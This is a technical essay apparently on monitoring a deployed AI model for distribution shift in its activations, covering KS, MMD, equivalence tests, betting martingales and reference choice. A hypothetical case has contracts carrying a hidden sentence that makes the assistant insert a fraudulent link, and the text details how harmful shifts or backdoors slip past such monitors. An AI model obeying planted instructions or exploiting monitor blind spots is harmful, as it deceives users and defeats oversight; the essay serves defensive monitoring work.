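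*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a version for classifiers that also allows for concept shift by adding a term for the average change in the correct label. If a new law changes the right answer to 2% of users' questions, the limit on the error rate rises by two percentage points. The paper uses a distance that is twice the total variation distance, so its limit is looser than it needs to be. In lecture slides on adaptation, Mohri gives a similar bound for any loss with a known maximum and then asks whether it is informative.

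The operator usually can't estimate the total variation distance between live and reference activations. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, explain why estimating it directly from sample frequencies fails. Suppose the live sample contains 1,000 activation vectors. Because such vectors almost never repeat, the event "the vector is one of these 1,000" has a share of 100% in the live sample and 0% in the reference sample. The estimated distance is therefore 1, the maximum, even if nothing has changed, and more data doesn't help.

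A classifier can show that the total variation distance is large. If its true accuracy is 0.55, for example, the distance is at least 0.10. But a guarantee about the evaluation requires an upper limit on the distance, and a classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't provide one, because another classifier might do better.

### From inputs to activations

The derivation also works for activations, but it needs a stronger assumption. For every vector *z*, the evaluation inputs that produce *z* must have the same average loss as the live inputs that produce it. The total variation distance between the two distributions of activations then bounds the change in the rate.

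Covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee that a representation has the same mean label in the evaluation and in live traffic. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues) defines a representation's label as the mean label of the inputs that share it. Those inputs can have different labels, so the mean depends on how common each input is, which may differ between the two.

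Suppose contracts make up 5% of both the evaluation prompts and the live requests. In live traffic, a fifth of the contracts contain a hidden sentence that tells the assistant to add a fraudulent link, and the assistant always obeys. The operator averages activations over thousands of tokens, so suppose the hidden sentence does not change the average. The averaged activations then have the same distribution in both samples, yet 1% of live answers are harmful. The assistant responds to any given text as before, so this is covariate shift in the inputs, but it looks like concept shift in the activations.

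The general bound for activations has a second term for this:

|live rate − evaluated rate| ≤ TV(activations) + average gap in loss at the same activation

where the average is over live traffic. In the contract example the first term is zero and the second is 1%. The second term vanishes if every input has its own vector, or if the vector captures everything that affects the outcome. The activations of every token at every layer would determine how likely the model is to give each possible answer, but a single vector from one layer need not. An operator can't check the second term without judging live answers.

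### Small KS and MMD values

Sriperumbudur and colleagues treat total variation, KS and MMD as members of one family. The definition of MMD as the largest difference between a function's averages fits all three, and they differ only in which functions they include:

- Total variation includes every function with values between 0 and 1, and so always includes the loss.
- KS includes only functions that equal 1 up to some cutoff and 0 beyond it.
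- MMD includes only functions whose norm is at most 1, where the norm comes from the kernel and is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

Leaving functions out can only lower the maximum, so KS and MMD can be small while the loss changes a lot. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the KS and total variation distances differ greatly. Suppose 2,000 points on a line are numbered in order. Evaluation inputs fall only on the odd points and live inputs only on the even points, with equal probability for each point. The KS distance is 0.001, but the total variation distance is 1. A model that is right on every odd point and wrong on every even one has an error rate of 0% in the evaluation and 100% on live inputs.

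That example is artificial, but testing coordinates separately can cause the same problem in practice. In the earlier example of requests for chemical instructions, the KS distance is zero on both coordinates, but the total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.14. If the assistant gives a harmful answer whenever the two features occur together, the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 8%.

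MMD values are hard to interpret in high dimensions. If activations have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, the kernel width is near the median distance, and the mean of all live traffic moves by five standard deviations, the MMD is only about 0.047, even though the total variation distance is 0.99 and the two distributions barely overlap. A large MMD does prove that total variation is large, because with a Gaussian kernel total variation is at least half the MMD, but a small MMD doesn't generally imply that total variation is small.

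MMD does give a guarantee if the loss is smooth enough. Let *m*(*z*) be the expected loss at activation *z*, again the same in both samples, and let ‖*m*‖ be its norm. Dividing *m* by its norm gives a function that MMD includes, so

|live rate − evaluated rate| ≤ ‖m‖ · MMD

The operator, however, doesn't know the norm. For a Gaussian kernel, a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 has no finite norm, so the bound gives no limit for a model that switches abruptly from refusing to complying. Even a gradual change can have a large norm. If the rate went from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in the five-standard-deviation example, the norm would be at least about 21. With that norm, guaranteeing that the rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points requires an MMD below 0.00005. The estimation error of MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for samples of *n* vectors, so the simplest estimate would need over 500 million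 vectors per sample to get that low, even if the distribution of activations hadn't changed.

The *different domains* paper takes another route and counts only events that a limited class of classifiers can pick out. For any classifier in the class, Ben-David and colleagues prove that

live error ≤ evaluated error + g + λ

where *g* is the largest gap between evaluation and live traffic in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier achieves on both.

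The operator could apply this bound to linear probes that predict from the activations whether an answer is harmful. A probe that labels every answer harmless has an error rate equal to the rate of harmful answers, so that rate can rise by at most *g* + λ. If one probe could identify harmful answers almost perfectly in both settings, λ would be small. The operator can estimate *g* from unlabelled activations, but λ depends on live outcomes. The guaranteed precision is also poor, since with 4,096 coordinates the paper's formula requires about 4 trillion vectors per sample to bring the sampling error down to 0.001.

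### A harmless shift and a harmful one

Suppose the company launches the assistant in Brazil, and Portuguese rises from 5% of requests in the reference sample to 35% of live traffic. Suppose also that the assistant answers 0.05% of requests harmfully in every language. If one coordinate separates Portuguese from the other languages, the KS distance on it is 0.30, more than three times the corrected threshold of 0.089, and the operator gets an alarm. The bound allows the harmful rate to rise by 30 percentage points, but the rate is still 0.05%. The test correctly detected a change in the inputs, but the evaluation result still applies.

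Suppose instead that 4% of live requests use a new trick that always produces a harmful answer, while the other 96% are like the reference requests and never produce one. The live rate of harmful answers is then 4%, forty times the upper bound from the evaluation. Even if one coordinate completely separates the new requests from the rest, the KS distance on that coordinate is 0.04, less than half the corrected threshold, so the operator will almost certainly miss them. An operator who chose that coordinate in advance and tested nothing else would still miss them about half the time.

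The other tests do little better. A perfect classifier would reach a true accuracy of 0.52 and set off an alarm in about 35% of windows. A test on the means reaches 80% power only when new requests make up about 14% of the total, even if they lie five standard deviations from the others.

Judging answers works much better here than testing a thousand activation vectors. Staff who read 100 randomly chosen live answers would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that is harmful.

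### Equivalence tests

If a test would probably have missed the 4% of harmful requests, its failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that they are absent. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) make this point about tests of distributions in general. They add that with enough data a standard test will reject almost any null hypothesis of exact equality, because two real populations are hardly ever identical.

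An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the distance is at least some margin θ, and rejecting it is evidence that the distributions are close. At a 5% level, the chance of wrongly concluding that two distributions are equivalent is at most 5%. Drug researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one. The simplest version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above θ and one to rule out a difference below −θ, and the result is equivalence if both reject.

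Liu and Gandy describe two equivalence tests based on MMD. One approximates the distribution of the squared MMD estimate as normal and declares equivalence if the estimate is far enough below θ², where θ is the equivalence margin. It has high power, but when θ is small the approximation breaks down and the test declares equivalence too often. The other test uses the fact that the true distance is at most the measured distance plus the distances between each sample and its own population. It estimates the sum of those sampling distances by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement, and declares equivalence if the measured distance plus the 95th percentile of that sum is less than θ. This test controls errors better when θ is small but has less power.

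The operator's samples are too small to establish equivalence within a useful margin. With independent Gaussian coordinates, the measured MMD would be about 0.03 even if the distributions were identical, and the allowance for sampling error is about 0.04. The operator can therefore conclude equivalence from the second test only for margins above about 0.07. With larger samples and a margin of 0.1, the test would show equivalence in the example where live traffic moves by five standard deviations, because the MMD there is only 0.047. That result would be correct about MMD but would provide very little information about harmful answers.

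The operator has to base the margin on how much harm they are willing to tolerate. Liu and Gandy also propose computing it from the data, as the smallest margin that gives the test a chosen power. A margin computed this way reflects what the sample can establish, which may be far from what the evaluation requires.

An equivalence test on judged answers avoids this problem because its margin is a rate of harmful answers. As with the evaluation prompts, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 judged answers with no harmful ones. If the true rate is 0.02%, the operator has only a 55% chance of passing. With 6,300 judged answers, the operator can allow up to two harmful ones, and the chance of passing rises to 87%.

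### Alarms with a built-in tolerance

A test can also allow for small changes without being an equivalence test. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built an alarm that ignores changes up to a tolerance ε. It differs from the other two kinds of test in its null hypothesis:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
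| Standard two-sample test | The distance is zero | The distributions differ |
| Alarm with a tolerance | The distance is at most ε | They differ by more than ε |
| Equivalence test | The distance is at least θ | They differ by less than θ |

The audit compares a model with a later version of it. The auditor gives both versions the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, then bets on how the two versions' scores will differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

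(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where *b* and *b*′ are the two scores and φ is the network's output. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than exp(ε), so the bettor can't expect to gain. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The auditor can check after every prompt and raise an alarm when it does.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and saved ten versions of each along the way. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, their audit detected a change in even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When it compared a model with itself under different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

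They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, which made its answers more toxic. They set ε to 0.0038, the distance they got from changing only the sampling settings, and the audit detected all five versions in every run. As they raised ε towards a version's true distance, the audit detected that version less often.

Unlike the activation test, the audit measures behaviour directly. It gives both models the same prompts, however, so it can detect a change in the model but not in the traffic. It also needs a function that can score the behaviour, and Richter and colleagues warn that it may miss isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts seldom trigger. When the audit raises no alarm, the auditor has no evidence that the change is smaller than ε because, as Liu and Gandy point out, a test whose null hypothesis is that two distributions are close can't establish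 that they are.

### Importance weighting

When traffic has shifted, the operator can try to correct the evaluation result instead of discarding it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) lists importance weighting and minimising an upper bound as the two common strategies for adapting a model without labels from the new setting. Importance weighting can also re-estimate a rate. The operator gives each evaluation prompt the weight

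w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

and takes the weighted average of the losses. Under covariate shift, this average estimates the live rate.

In the earlier example, long documents make up 30% of live traffic and the assistant answers 1% of them harmfully. If they also made up 10% of the evaluation, the evaluated rate would be 0.1%. Prompts with long documents would get a weight of 3 and the others about 0.78, and the weighted rate would be 0.3%, which is the true live rate. The unequal weights would reduce precision, making the 3,000 prompts worth about 2,080 equally weighted ones.

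In practice the operator has to estimate the weights, which can be done by training a classifier to tell live activations from reference ones. The classifier's odds for "live", adjusted for the sample sizes, estimate the ratio of live to reference density at each activation, and this ratio is the weight. Weighting by activations also requires the expected loss at each activation to be the same in both samples. Estimates of the ratio can fail badly in high dimensions, as later experiments show.

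Weighting also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new setting must also be possible in the old one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state this condition in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. In the original example, the evaluation contains no long documents, so no weighting of its prompts can show how the assistant handles them. The weighted rate stays at zero, while the live rate is 0.3%.

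Very thin overlap between the evaluation prompts and live traffic is almost as bad as none. Suppose a kind of request makes up 4% of live traffic but only three of the 3,000 evaluation prompts. Each of those three prompts gets a weight of 40 to match live traffic. Even if the assistant answered all three safely, its rate of harmful answers to such requests could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. These requests alone could add 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate of harmful answers in live traffic.

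### What unlabelled data cannot establish

Estimating live accuracy from unlabelled traffic requires assumptions about the shift, even with more traffic or a better test. Garg and colleagues prove this for someone who knows the exact evaluation distribution, including its labels, and the exact distribution of live inputs. That person can work out an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy only if the assumptions determine how live inputs relate to their labels. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled traffic works for every kind of shift.

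The paper illustrates this with covariate shift and label shift. In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have flu, and fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of the others. A program diagnoses flu in everyone, so it is wrong half the time. The next month, the share of patients with fever rises from 50% to 68%.

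If flu has become more common and its symptoms haven't changed, 80% of patients now have it and the program's error rate is 20%. If more people with fever are coming in but the chance of flu given fever hasn't changed, 61% have flu and the error rate is 39%. The clinic sees the same symptoms either way, so it can't tell which is true without testing some patients for flu.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves a related result about training classifiers. Even when covariate shift holds and the measured distance between the inputs is small, it may be impossible to learn a good classifier without labels from the new setting. The proof uses the odd and even points again. Evaluation data cover only the odd points, so the even points could all have the label 1 or all have the label 0. The available data are the same in both cases, and any classifier's error rates in the two cases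 add up to 100%, so every learning method produces a classifier that is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

The construction also applies to monitoring. A monitor that receives only evaluation results and unlabelled live inputs gets identical data in both cases, so it has to give the same verdict. Yet a deployed model that outputs 1 on every even point is always right in one case and always wrong in the other. The problem remains under the overlap condition because, as Ben-David and colleagues note, the evaluation distribution could include the even points with such a tiny probability that a sample of any realistic size would contain none of them.

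They also show that importance weighting can make a trained classifier much better or much worse. They give two examples with the same training data and the same live inputs, all of which come from a small region that the training data also cover. Weighting reduces the error from 100% to nearly zero if the labels in that region stay the same, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% if the labels flip.

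In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues write that they don't expect such cases in realistic problems if the class of classifiers is rich enough. That is plausible for tasks such as labelling parts of speech, where the same rules of grammar apply to news and to medical abstracts. It is less reassuring for a safety evaluation, because some users deliberately search for requests that look ordinary but make the model fail.

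Stronger assumptions help, but not always enough. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the number of examples needed to learn grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two settings are related. In some cases most of these examples can be unlabelled, so live traffic is still useful to a learner who has good reason to believe the assumptions.

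### The case for routine statistical monitoring

These limits don't rule out routine use of the tests, provided that a test on inputs isn't the last step. Dolin and colleagues argue for this approach in digital health. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Where monitoring exists, they write, clinicians often do it by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline in performance.

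One proposal is to test the inputs first and, if they have changed, test the model's errors. The test on errors uses either the tolerance or a fixed minimum as its standard. Staff then look for the groups of patients where the model has got worse, collect more labels there and recalibrate the model. A further test compares the joint distribution of inputs and correct predictions, which can reveal a decline in one group even when the average is stable.

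Dolin and colleagues compare this approach with models that keep learning after release, which need frequent labels and are hard to audit because they keep changing. Hypothesis tests have stated error rates and leave the model fixed until someone decides to change it. These are good reasons to test regularly, but staff who check performance only after an input alarm will miss concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and will probably miss the 4% of requests in the earlier example. Judging a small random sample of cases in every period would cover both.

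The performance test by Dolin and colleagues, like the audit by Richter and colleagues, has a tolerance built into its null hypothesis. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues describe the test as useful for that purpose. A hospital that wants to show that its model still works has to reverse the hypotheses and collect enough labelled cases to reject the claim that performance has fallen too far.

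## Dependent samples, repeated testing and an uncertain reference

The thresholds calculated so far assume that the operator runs one test comparing 1,000 independent live requests with a sample from a well-defined population. In practice, requests arrive in related groups, the operator tests every day, and authors choose the evaluation prompts instead of sampling them.

### Why live requests are related

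In most chat systems, each new turn sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the operator averages activations over all tokens, the vectors for the ninth and tenth requests in a conversation will therefore be very similar. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each request's opening text a platform running thousands of models had already processed for another request. For most requests, the share was either close to zero or nearly complete.

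Many requests also come from the same users. The platform received 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users in a year. Most users sent relatively few, but a small number sent a great many, and Nixon and colleagues suggest that some of these heavy users are automated applications. A program may use one template for all its requests, so that thousands of them differ only in a name or a paragraph. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) traced most bursts of traffic and most changes in request length in Alibaba's cloud service to a few large clients, while most clients behaved predictably. *FineServe* (2026) also found bursts and attributes them to normal use rather than a few unusual days.

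Events can link requests from otherwise unconnected people. In the hour after an earthquake, thousands of users may ask about aftershocks.

### The design effect

Related requests carry less information than independent ones. Suppose that each session has *m* requests, and that any two requests in a session have correlation ρ on the quantity the operator averages. For the KS test, that quantity is whether a coordinate's value is at most *z*. The correlation multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

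design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the operator's 1,000 requests come from 100 sessions of 10 and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the effective sample size is about 270 requests. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be 100, the number of sessions.

With 270 live requests instead of 1,000, the KS threshold for one coordinate rises from about 0.050 to about 0.086, and the corrected threshold for all 4,096 coordinates rises from 0.089 to 0.156. If the operator keeps using 0.050, and the correlation is the same at every cutoff, the false alarm rate for one coordinate is about 58% instead of 5%.

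A single heavy user can reduce the effective sample size more than many ordinary sessions do. If one program sends 100 of the window's 1,000 requests from the same template, and each pair of those 100 has a correlation of 0.9, the window carries only as much information as about 100 independent requests, even if the other 900 are unrelated.

The correlation also differs between coordinates. People rarely change language during a conversation, so a coordinate that encodes language may have a ρ close to 1, while one that responds to a particular word may have a ρ near zero. The operator can estimate ρ for each coordinate from stored traffic, or choose a test that doesn't require it.

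### Sampling, shuffling and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to keep one random request from each session. The remaining 100 requests are independent if the sessions are, but the threshold for one coordinate rises to 0.138 because the discarded requests also contained information. The sample also gives a fifty-turn session the same weight as a one-turn session. If harmful answers tend to come late in long conversations, the sample leaves out most of the relevant requests. Leong recommends this kind of sampling for strongly related traffic, but warns that it doesn't by itself make the requests exchangeable. For example, the same user may open several sessions.

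A permutation test can use every request if the operator shuffles whole sessions. Suppose the reference is 300 sessions of 10 requests from an earlier month. The operator pools them with the 100 live sessions, randomly labels 100 of the 400 sessions as live, and recomputes the statistic. Repeating this shows how much the statistic varies when related requests stay together. For one coordinate, the threshold would be about 0.095, slightly above 0.086 because the reference requests are now related too.

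Session permutation works for the KS test, MMD and classifiers. With a classifier, the operator also has to put all requests from a session in either the training data or the held-out data. Otherwise the classifier can recognise a held-out request because it trained on other turns of the same conversation, and so beat chance even when nothing has changed.

The main drawback is that the reference has to consist of comparable sessions. The operator can't swap single evaluation prompts with ten-turn conversations, because the difference in structure alone would trigger an alarm. If a few customers supply most of the sessions, the operator has to shuffle by customer, which may leave too few units for a useful test.

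For MMD, Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, leave the data in order and multiply the terms of the statistic by random weights. One way to generate the weights is

W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · ε_t

where ε_t is a new standard normal random number at each step and *l* controls how slowly the weights change. Neighbouring observations get similar weights, so the reweighted statistics vary roughly as the original does under dependence. Their 95th percentile becomes the threshold.

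Chwialkowski and colleagues tested the wild bootstrap on synthetic sounds and on output from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm whose successive results depend on one another. When the distributions were the same, an ordinary permutation test with an intended false alarm rate of 5% wrongly reported a difference in 53–68% of comparisons involving the sampler and in at least 96.5% of those between sounds. The wild bootstrap reduced these rates to 5–11% for the sampler and 11–15% for the sounds. When the sounds did differ, it detected the difference 60% of the time with samples of 300 and 200, and 99.5% of the time with samples of 900 and 600.

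The method is reliable only in large samples, and it assumes that the distribution is stable over time and that dependence fades quickly with distance in the sequence. Requests from many users interleave, so two turns of a conversation may be hundreds of positions apart. The operator would first have to group requests by session.

None of these remedies deals with an event, such as an earthquake, that affects many sessions at once. To account for such events, the operator can compare many past days with the reference and set the threshold above nearly all the differences found on ordinary days. This requires a long record of days on which the evaluation is known to have applied. The record has to cover the full mix of traffic, because thresholds set on uniform data fail on mixed traffic.

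### Testing every day

If the operator runs a test at the 5% level every day and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Tests against the same reference sample are not independent, because an unrepresentative reference raises the statistic every day. False alarms then cluster, but their expected number is still 1.5 in 30 days.

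Dividing the 5% among 30 tests raises the threshold for one coordinate from 0.050 to 0.069, and dividing it among 365 raises it to 0.080. The operator has to decide in advance how long to monitor, and a longer plan lowers the power of every test.

Betting avoids fixing the number of tests. The audit by Richter and colleagues used it to compare two versions of a model, and Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, use it to build two-sample tests. In their setting, each new live vector *Y* comes with a new reference vector *X*:

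1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Using only earlier pairs, the bettor chooses a function *g* with values between −½ and ½, and a stake λ between −1 and 1.
3. The next pair arrives and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(g(Y) − g(X)).
4. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%.

If *X* and *Y* have the same distribution, g(Y) − g(X) is zero on average for any *g*, so no strategy can expect a gain. Statisticians call this kind of wealth process a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Suppose the bettor stops if the wealth reaches 20, which happens with probability *p*. The average final wealth is then at least 20*p*, but in a fair game it can't exceed the starting wealth of 1. So the operator can check after every request, as in the audit.

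In an earlier example, a coordinate was at most 0.4 for 62% of reference vectors and 55% of live ones. A bettor who knew this cutoff could set *g* to ½ above it and −½ below it. The best stake is about 14% of the wealth, and at that stake the wealth takes roughly 600 pairs to reach 20. A bettor who has to learn the cutoff and the stake needs more pairs. For MMD, *g* is the smooth function that has best separated the samples so far. The test needs no shuffling.

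A confidence sequence gives a similar guarantee for an estimate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. One simple construction allows the interval after observation *t* an error probability of 5%/(t(t + 1)), because these probabilities add up to 5% over all *t*. For the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives ±0.094, compared with ±0.043 for a single interval, though better constructions give narrower intervals.

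*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn such a sequence into an alarm. The operator adds a tolerance to an upper confidence limit for the reference, and the alarm goes off when the lower end of the live interval exceeds the total. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates for the reference limit and the live interval.

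### Reusing a fixed reference

Betting on pairs uses up one reference vector for each live request, so the 3,000 evaluation prompts would last for only three windows. To continue, the operator can reduce each vector to a score and rank every live score among the same 3,000 reference scores. If the reference scores represented their population exactly, a live score would exceed a fraction 0.5 of them on average. With a sample of 3,000, that average is typically off by about 0.005. A bettor who exploits this error with the best stake reaches a wealth of 20 after about 18,000 requests, even though nothing has changed.

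Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, showed in simulations that reusing a reference this way raises the false alarm rate, especially when the reference is small. Leong simulated streams of 500 unshifted scores. The betting test raised false alarms in at most 0.8% of streams when it used the true reference mean, but in 1.0% to 4.5% when it estimated that mean from 500 scores.

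One alternative is to add every live score to the reference, as older rank-based martingales do. This keeps the false alarm rate under control but weakens detection, because after a shift the new scores fill the reference and later ones start to look normal. Shaer and colleagues instead keep the reference fixed and subtract a correction for its possible error from the result of each bet. With 3,000 reference scores, the correction is about 0.025 times the stake, so wealth grows steadily only when the average rank is more than 0.025 away from ½. A new kind of request that scores above every reference prompt moves the average rank by half its share of traffic, so it would have to make up more than 5% of requests for wealth to grow steadily.

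Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the charge by working out the exact odds. The *n* reference scores divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps. If *c* earlier live scores have fallen into a gap, the probability that live score number *t* falls there is

(1 + c)/(n + t)

A gap that already contains a score is more likely to be wide, so the next score is more likely to fall in it. Bets at these odds are fair even though the reference stays the same. On heavily corrupted photographs, with 30 clean images as the reference, this method reached 80% detection after 23 images, while the method of Shaer and colleagues needed 3,757. With 50 reference images, the two methods needed 20 and 94 images.

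A better bet can't make up for a small reference indefinitely. An endless live stream reveals the live distribution, but it adds no information about the distribution behind the reference. For two Gaussians whose means differ by μ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia prove that the power of any test that controls false alarms for every distribution is at most

Φ(√n |μ| − 1.645)

at a 5% false alarm rate. With 3,000 reference scores and a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, that is about 50%, however long the operator monitors.

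Late shifts are also harder to detect quickly, because a bettor subject to the charge loses wealth before the shift. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found that the median detection delay of Shaer and colleagues' method grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unshifted observations. They divide the starting wealth among many bettors who begin at different times, so that one begins soon after the shift with its share intact. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no method with the same false alarm guarantee can do better in general.

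### What betting still assumes

Betting tests allow repeated checks, but they still assume that each request is independent of earlier ones when nothing has changed. In a live chat, a request about chemistry makes it likely that the next one is also about chemistry. A betting strategy that exploits this pattern can accumulate wealth, which the test counts as evidence of a shift, even when no shift has occurred. The operator can reduce this problem by betting once per session, for instance on the average score of its requests, but this doesn't remove dependence between sessions.

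Reducing activations to one score can also hide a change. Kuang and Xia simulated a change in which scores spread out equally in both directions. Tests that bet on whether live scores rank higher or lower than the reference almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while a test that bet on distance from the middle nearly always did. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that a drastic change can leave the ranks looking exactly as they did before, even for a score designed with full knowledge of the original distribution, so no test that bets on those ranks can detect it.

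### Choosing the reference

A two-sample test treats the evaluation prompts as a random sample from some population. Benchmark authors usually choose prompts for other purposes, such as covering a list of harms or finding cases that are hard for current models. If the prompts aren't a sample from anything, the test has no clear null hypothesis. If the 3,000 prompts are instead treated as the whole population, they certainly differ from live traffic, because most live requests aren't among them.

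Authors also write prompts in families. If the 3,000 prompts consist of 20 variants of each of 150 templates, and variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 286 independent prompts. With a live window equivalent to 270 independent prompts, this raises the threshold for one coordinate to 0.115.

The operator could use live traffic as the reference instead, either from the time of the evaluation or from a rolling window of recent weeks.

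| Reference | What an alarm indicates | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation prompts | Live requests differ from the prompts used for scoring | Will probably raise an alarm on the first day |
| Traffic from the time of the evaluation | Requests have changed since then | Depends on whether the result applied at that time |
| Rolling window | Requests have changed in recent weeks | Absorbs slow drift |

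Using the evaluation prompts as the reference connects the test most directly to the result, but the test may raise an alarm only because benchmarks and user prompts differ in format. Using traffic from the time of the evaluation avoids this problem, but to connect that traffic to the result, the operator has to judge a random sample of the answers from that period and check that the rate of harmful answers is within the margin. The test can then check for departures from a period in which the result is known to have applied.

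This reference goes out of date. Over the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, requests became longer and answers shorter. Traffic also followed daily and weekly cycles, and Xiang and colleagues found that average request length differed by a factor of up to 1.63 between parts of the same day. A reference from a single Tuesday morning would therefore trigger alarms at night. The operator should sample the reference across several whole weeks, or compare each window with reference traffic from the same time of the week.

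For long deployments with harmless drift, Leong recommends a rolling reference, but this can also hide slow changes that are harmful. Suppose a new use of the assistant gains half a percentage point of traffic each week, and the operator compares each week with the previous four. The new use's share is always 1.25 points above its average in the reference, so the KS distance never exceeds 0.0125, a quarter of the threshold for one coordinate. After a year the new use makes up 26% of traffic but has probably not triggered an alarm. With a fixed reference from the start of the year, the distance could reach the threshold of 0.05 after ten weeks.

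*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, describes the extreme case in which a harmful shift is present from the first live observation. A martingale that compares live data only with earlier live data then detects no change and doesn't grow. In *WATCH* (2025), Prinster, Han and colleagues propose martingales that adapt to mild changes in the inputs but still raise an alarm for harmful changes and for inputs far outside the earlier range.

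An operator can run two tests and divide the false alarm rate between them. One test uses a rolling window to catch sudden changes, and the other uses a fixed reference to catch slow ones. The fixed reference should change only when the operator judges a new sample of answers and finds that the evaluation result still applies. If it changes on a calendar schedule instead, drift can enter the reference without anyone checking its effect.

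### Changes to the model and its settings

A model update changes the weights, so the same text produces different vectors. If the company trains a new model from scratch, coordinate 17 of the old model's vectors has no particular relation to coordinate 17 of the new model's, so comparing them is meaningless.

A new system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation, has a similar effect. Attention carries information from the instructions into the vectors of later tokens, so the same user message produces different activations. Companies also lower a model's numerical precision to save memory. The rounding changes each vector slightly, but if it moves a coordinate in the same direction for every request, a test can detect it. For a Gaussian coordinate, a shift of one eighth of a standard deviation gives a KS distance of about 0.05.

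The operator can detect such changes by running a few stored inputs through the live system and comparing each new vector with the old one for the same input. This paired comparison removes the variation between requests, so twenty inputs may reveal a change that a two-sample test would need thousands to find.

The operator repairs the reference by rerunning all the stored inputs with the new model, instructions and precision, and replacing the old vectors. The reference and live vectors then come from the same system, so any remaining difference has to come from the inputs. This requires the full inputs, including system prompts and retrieved documents. If the company has deleted the text for privacy reasons and kept only the vectors, the old reference is useless after an update.

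Rerunning works well for single questions but less well for conversations. A stored conversation contains the old model's replies, and the new model might have replied differently, changing what the user wrote next. Live conversations will then differ from the rerun ones even if the users and their needs are the same. Tools that return different results cause the same mismatch.

Rerunning the inputs fixes the comparison of activations but doesn't update the evaluation results. Suppose the company adds an instruction to be as helpful as possible, and the assistant then answers some requests that it used to refuse. With a refreshed reference, the test raises no alarm because the users haven't changed, but the rate of harmful answers may have risen. After any change to the model or its instructions, the operator also has to score the answers again.

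### Choosing a layer after seeing the data

Picking the layer with the largest difference and testing it on the same data raises the false alarm rate. If 30 layers are each tested at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Layers of one model are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Kuang and Xia therefore require the operator to fix the rule that turns vectors into scores before seeing the reference or live data.

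When betting on fresh pairs of vectors, the bettor may switch layers at any time, as long as the choice for the next pair depends only on earlier pairs. With a reused reference, the operator can instead run Kuang and Xia's test on each of 30 layers, with every layer's score fixed in advance, and raise an alarm when the wealth for any layer reaches 600 rather than 20. Each layer then has at most a 1 in 600 chance of ever causing a false alarm, so the chance that any of the 30 does is at most 5%, even though the layers are correlated. If wealth grows by a constant percentage per request, reaching 600 takes about twice as many requests as reaching 20.

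## Experiments that detect shift from a model's own layers

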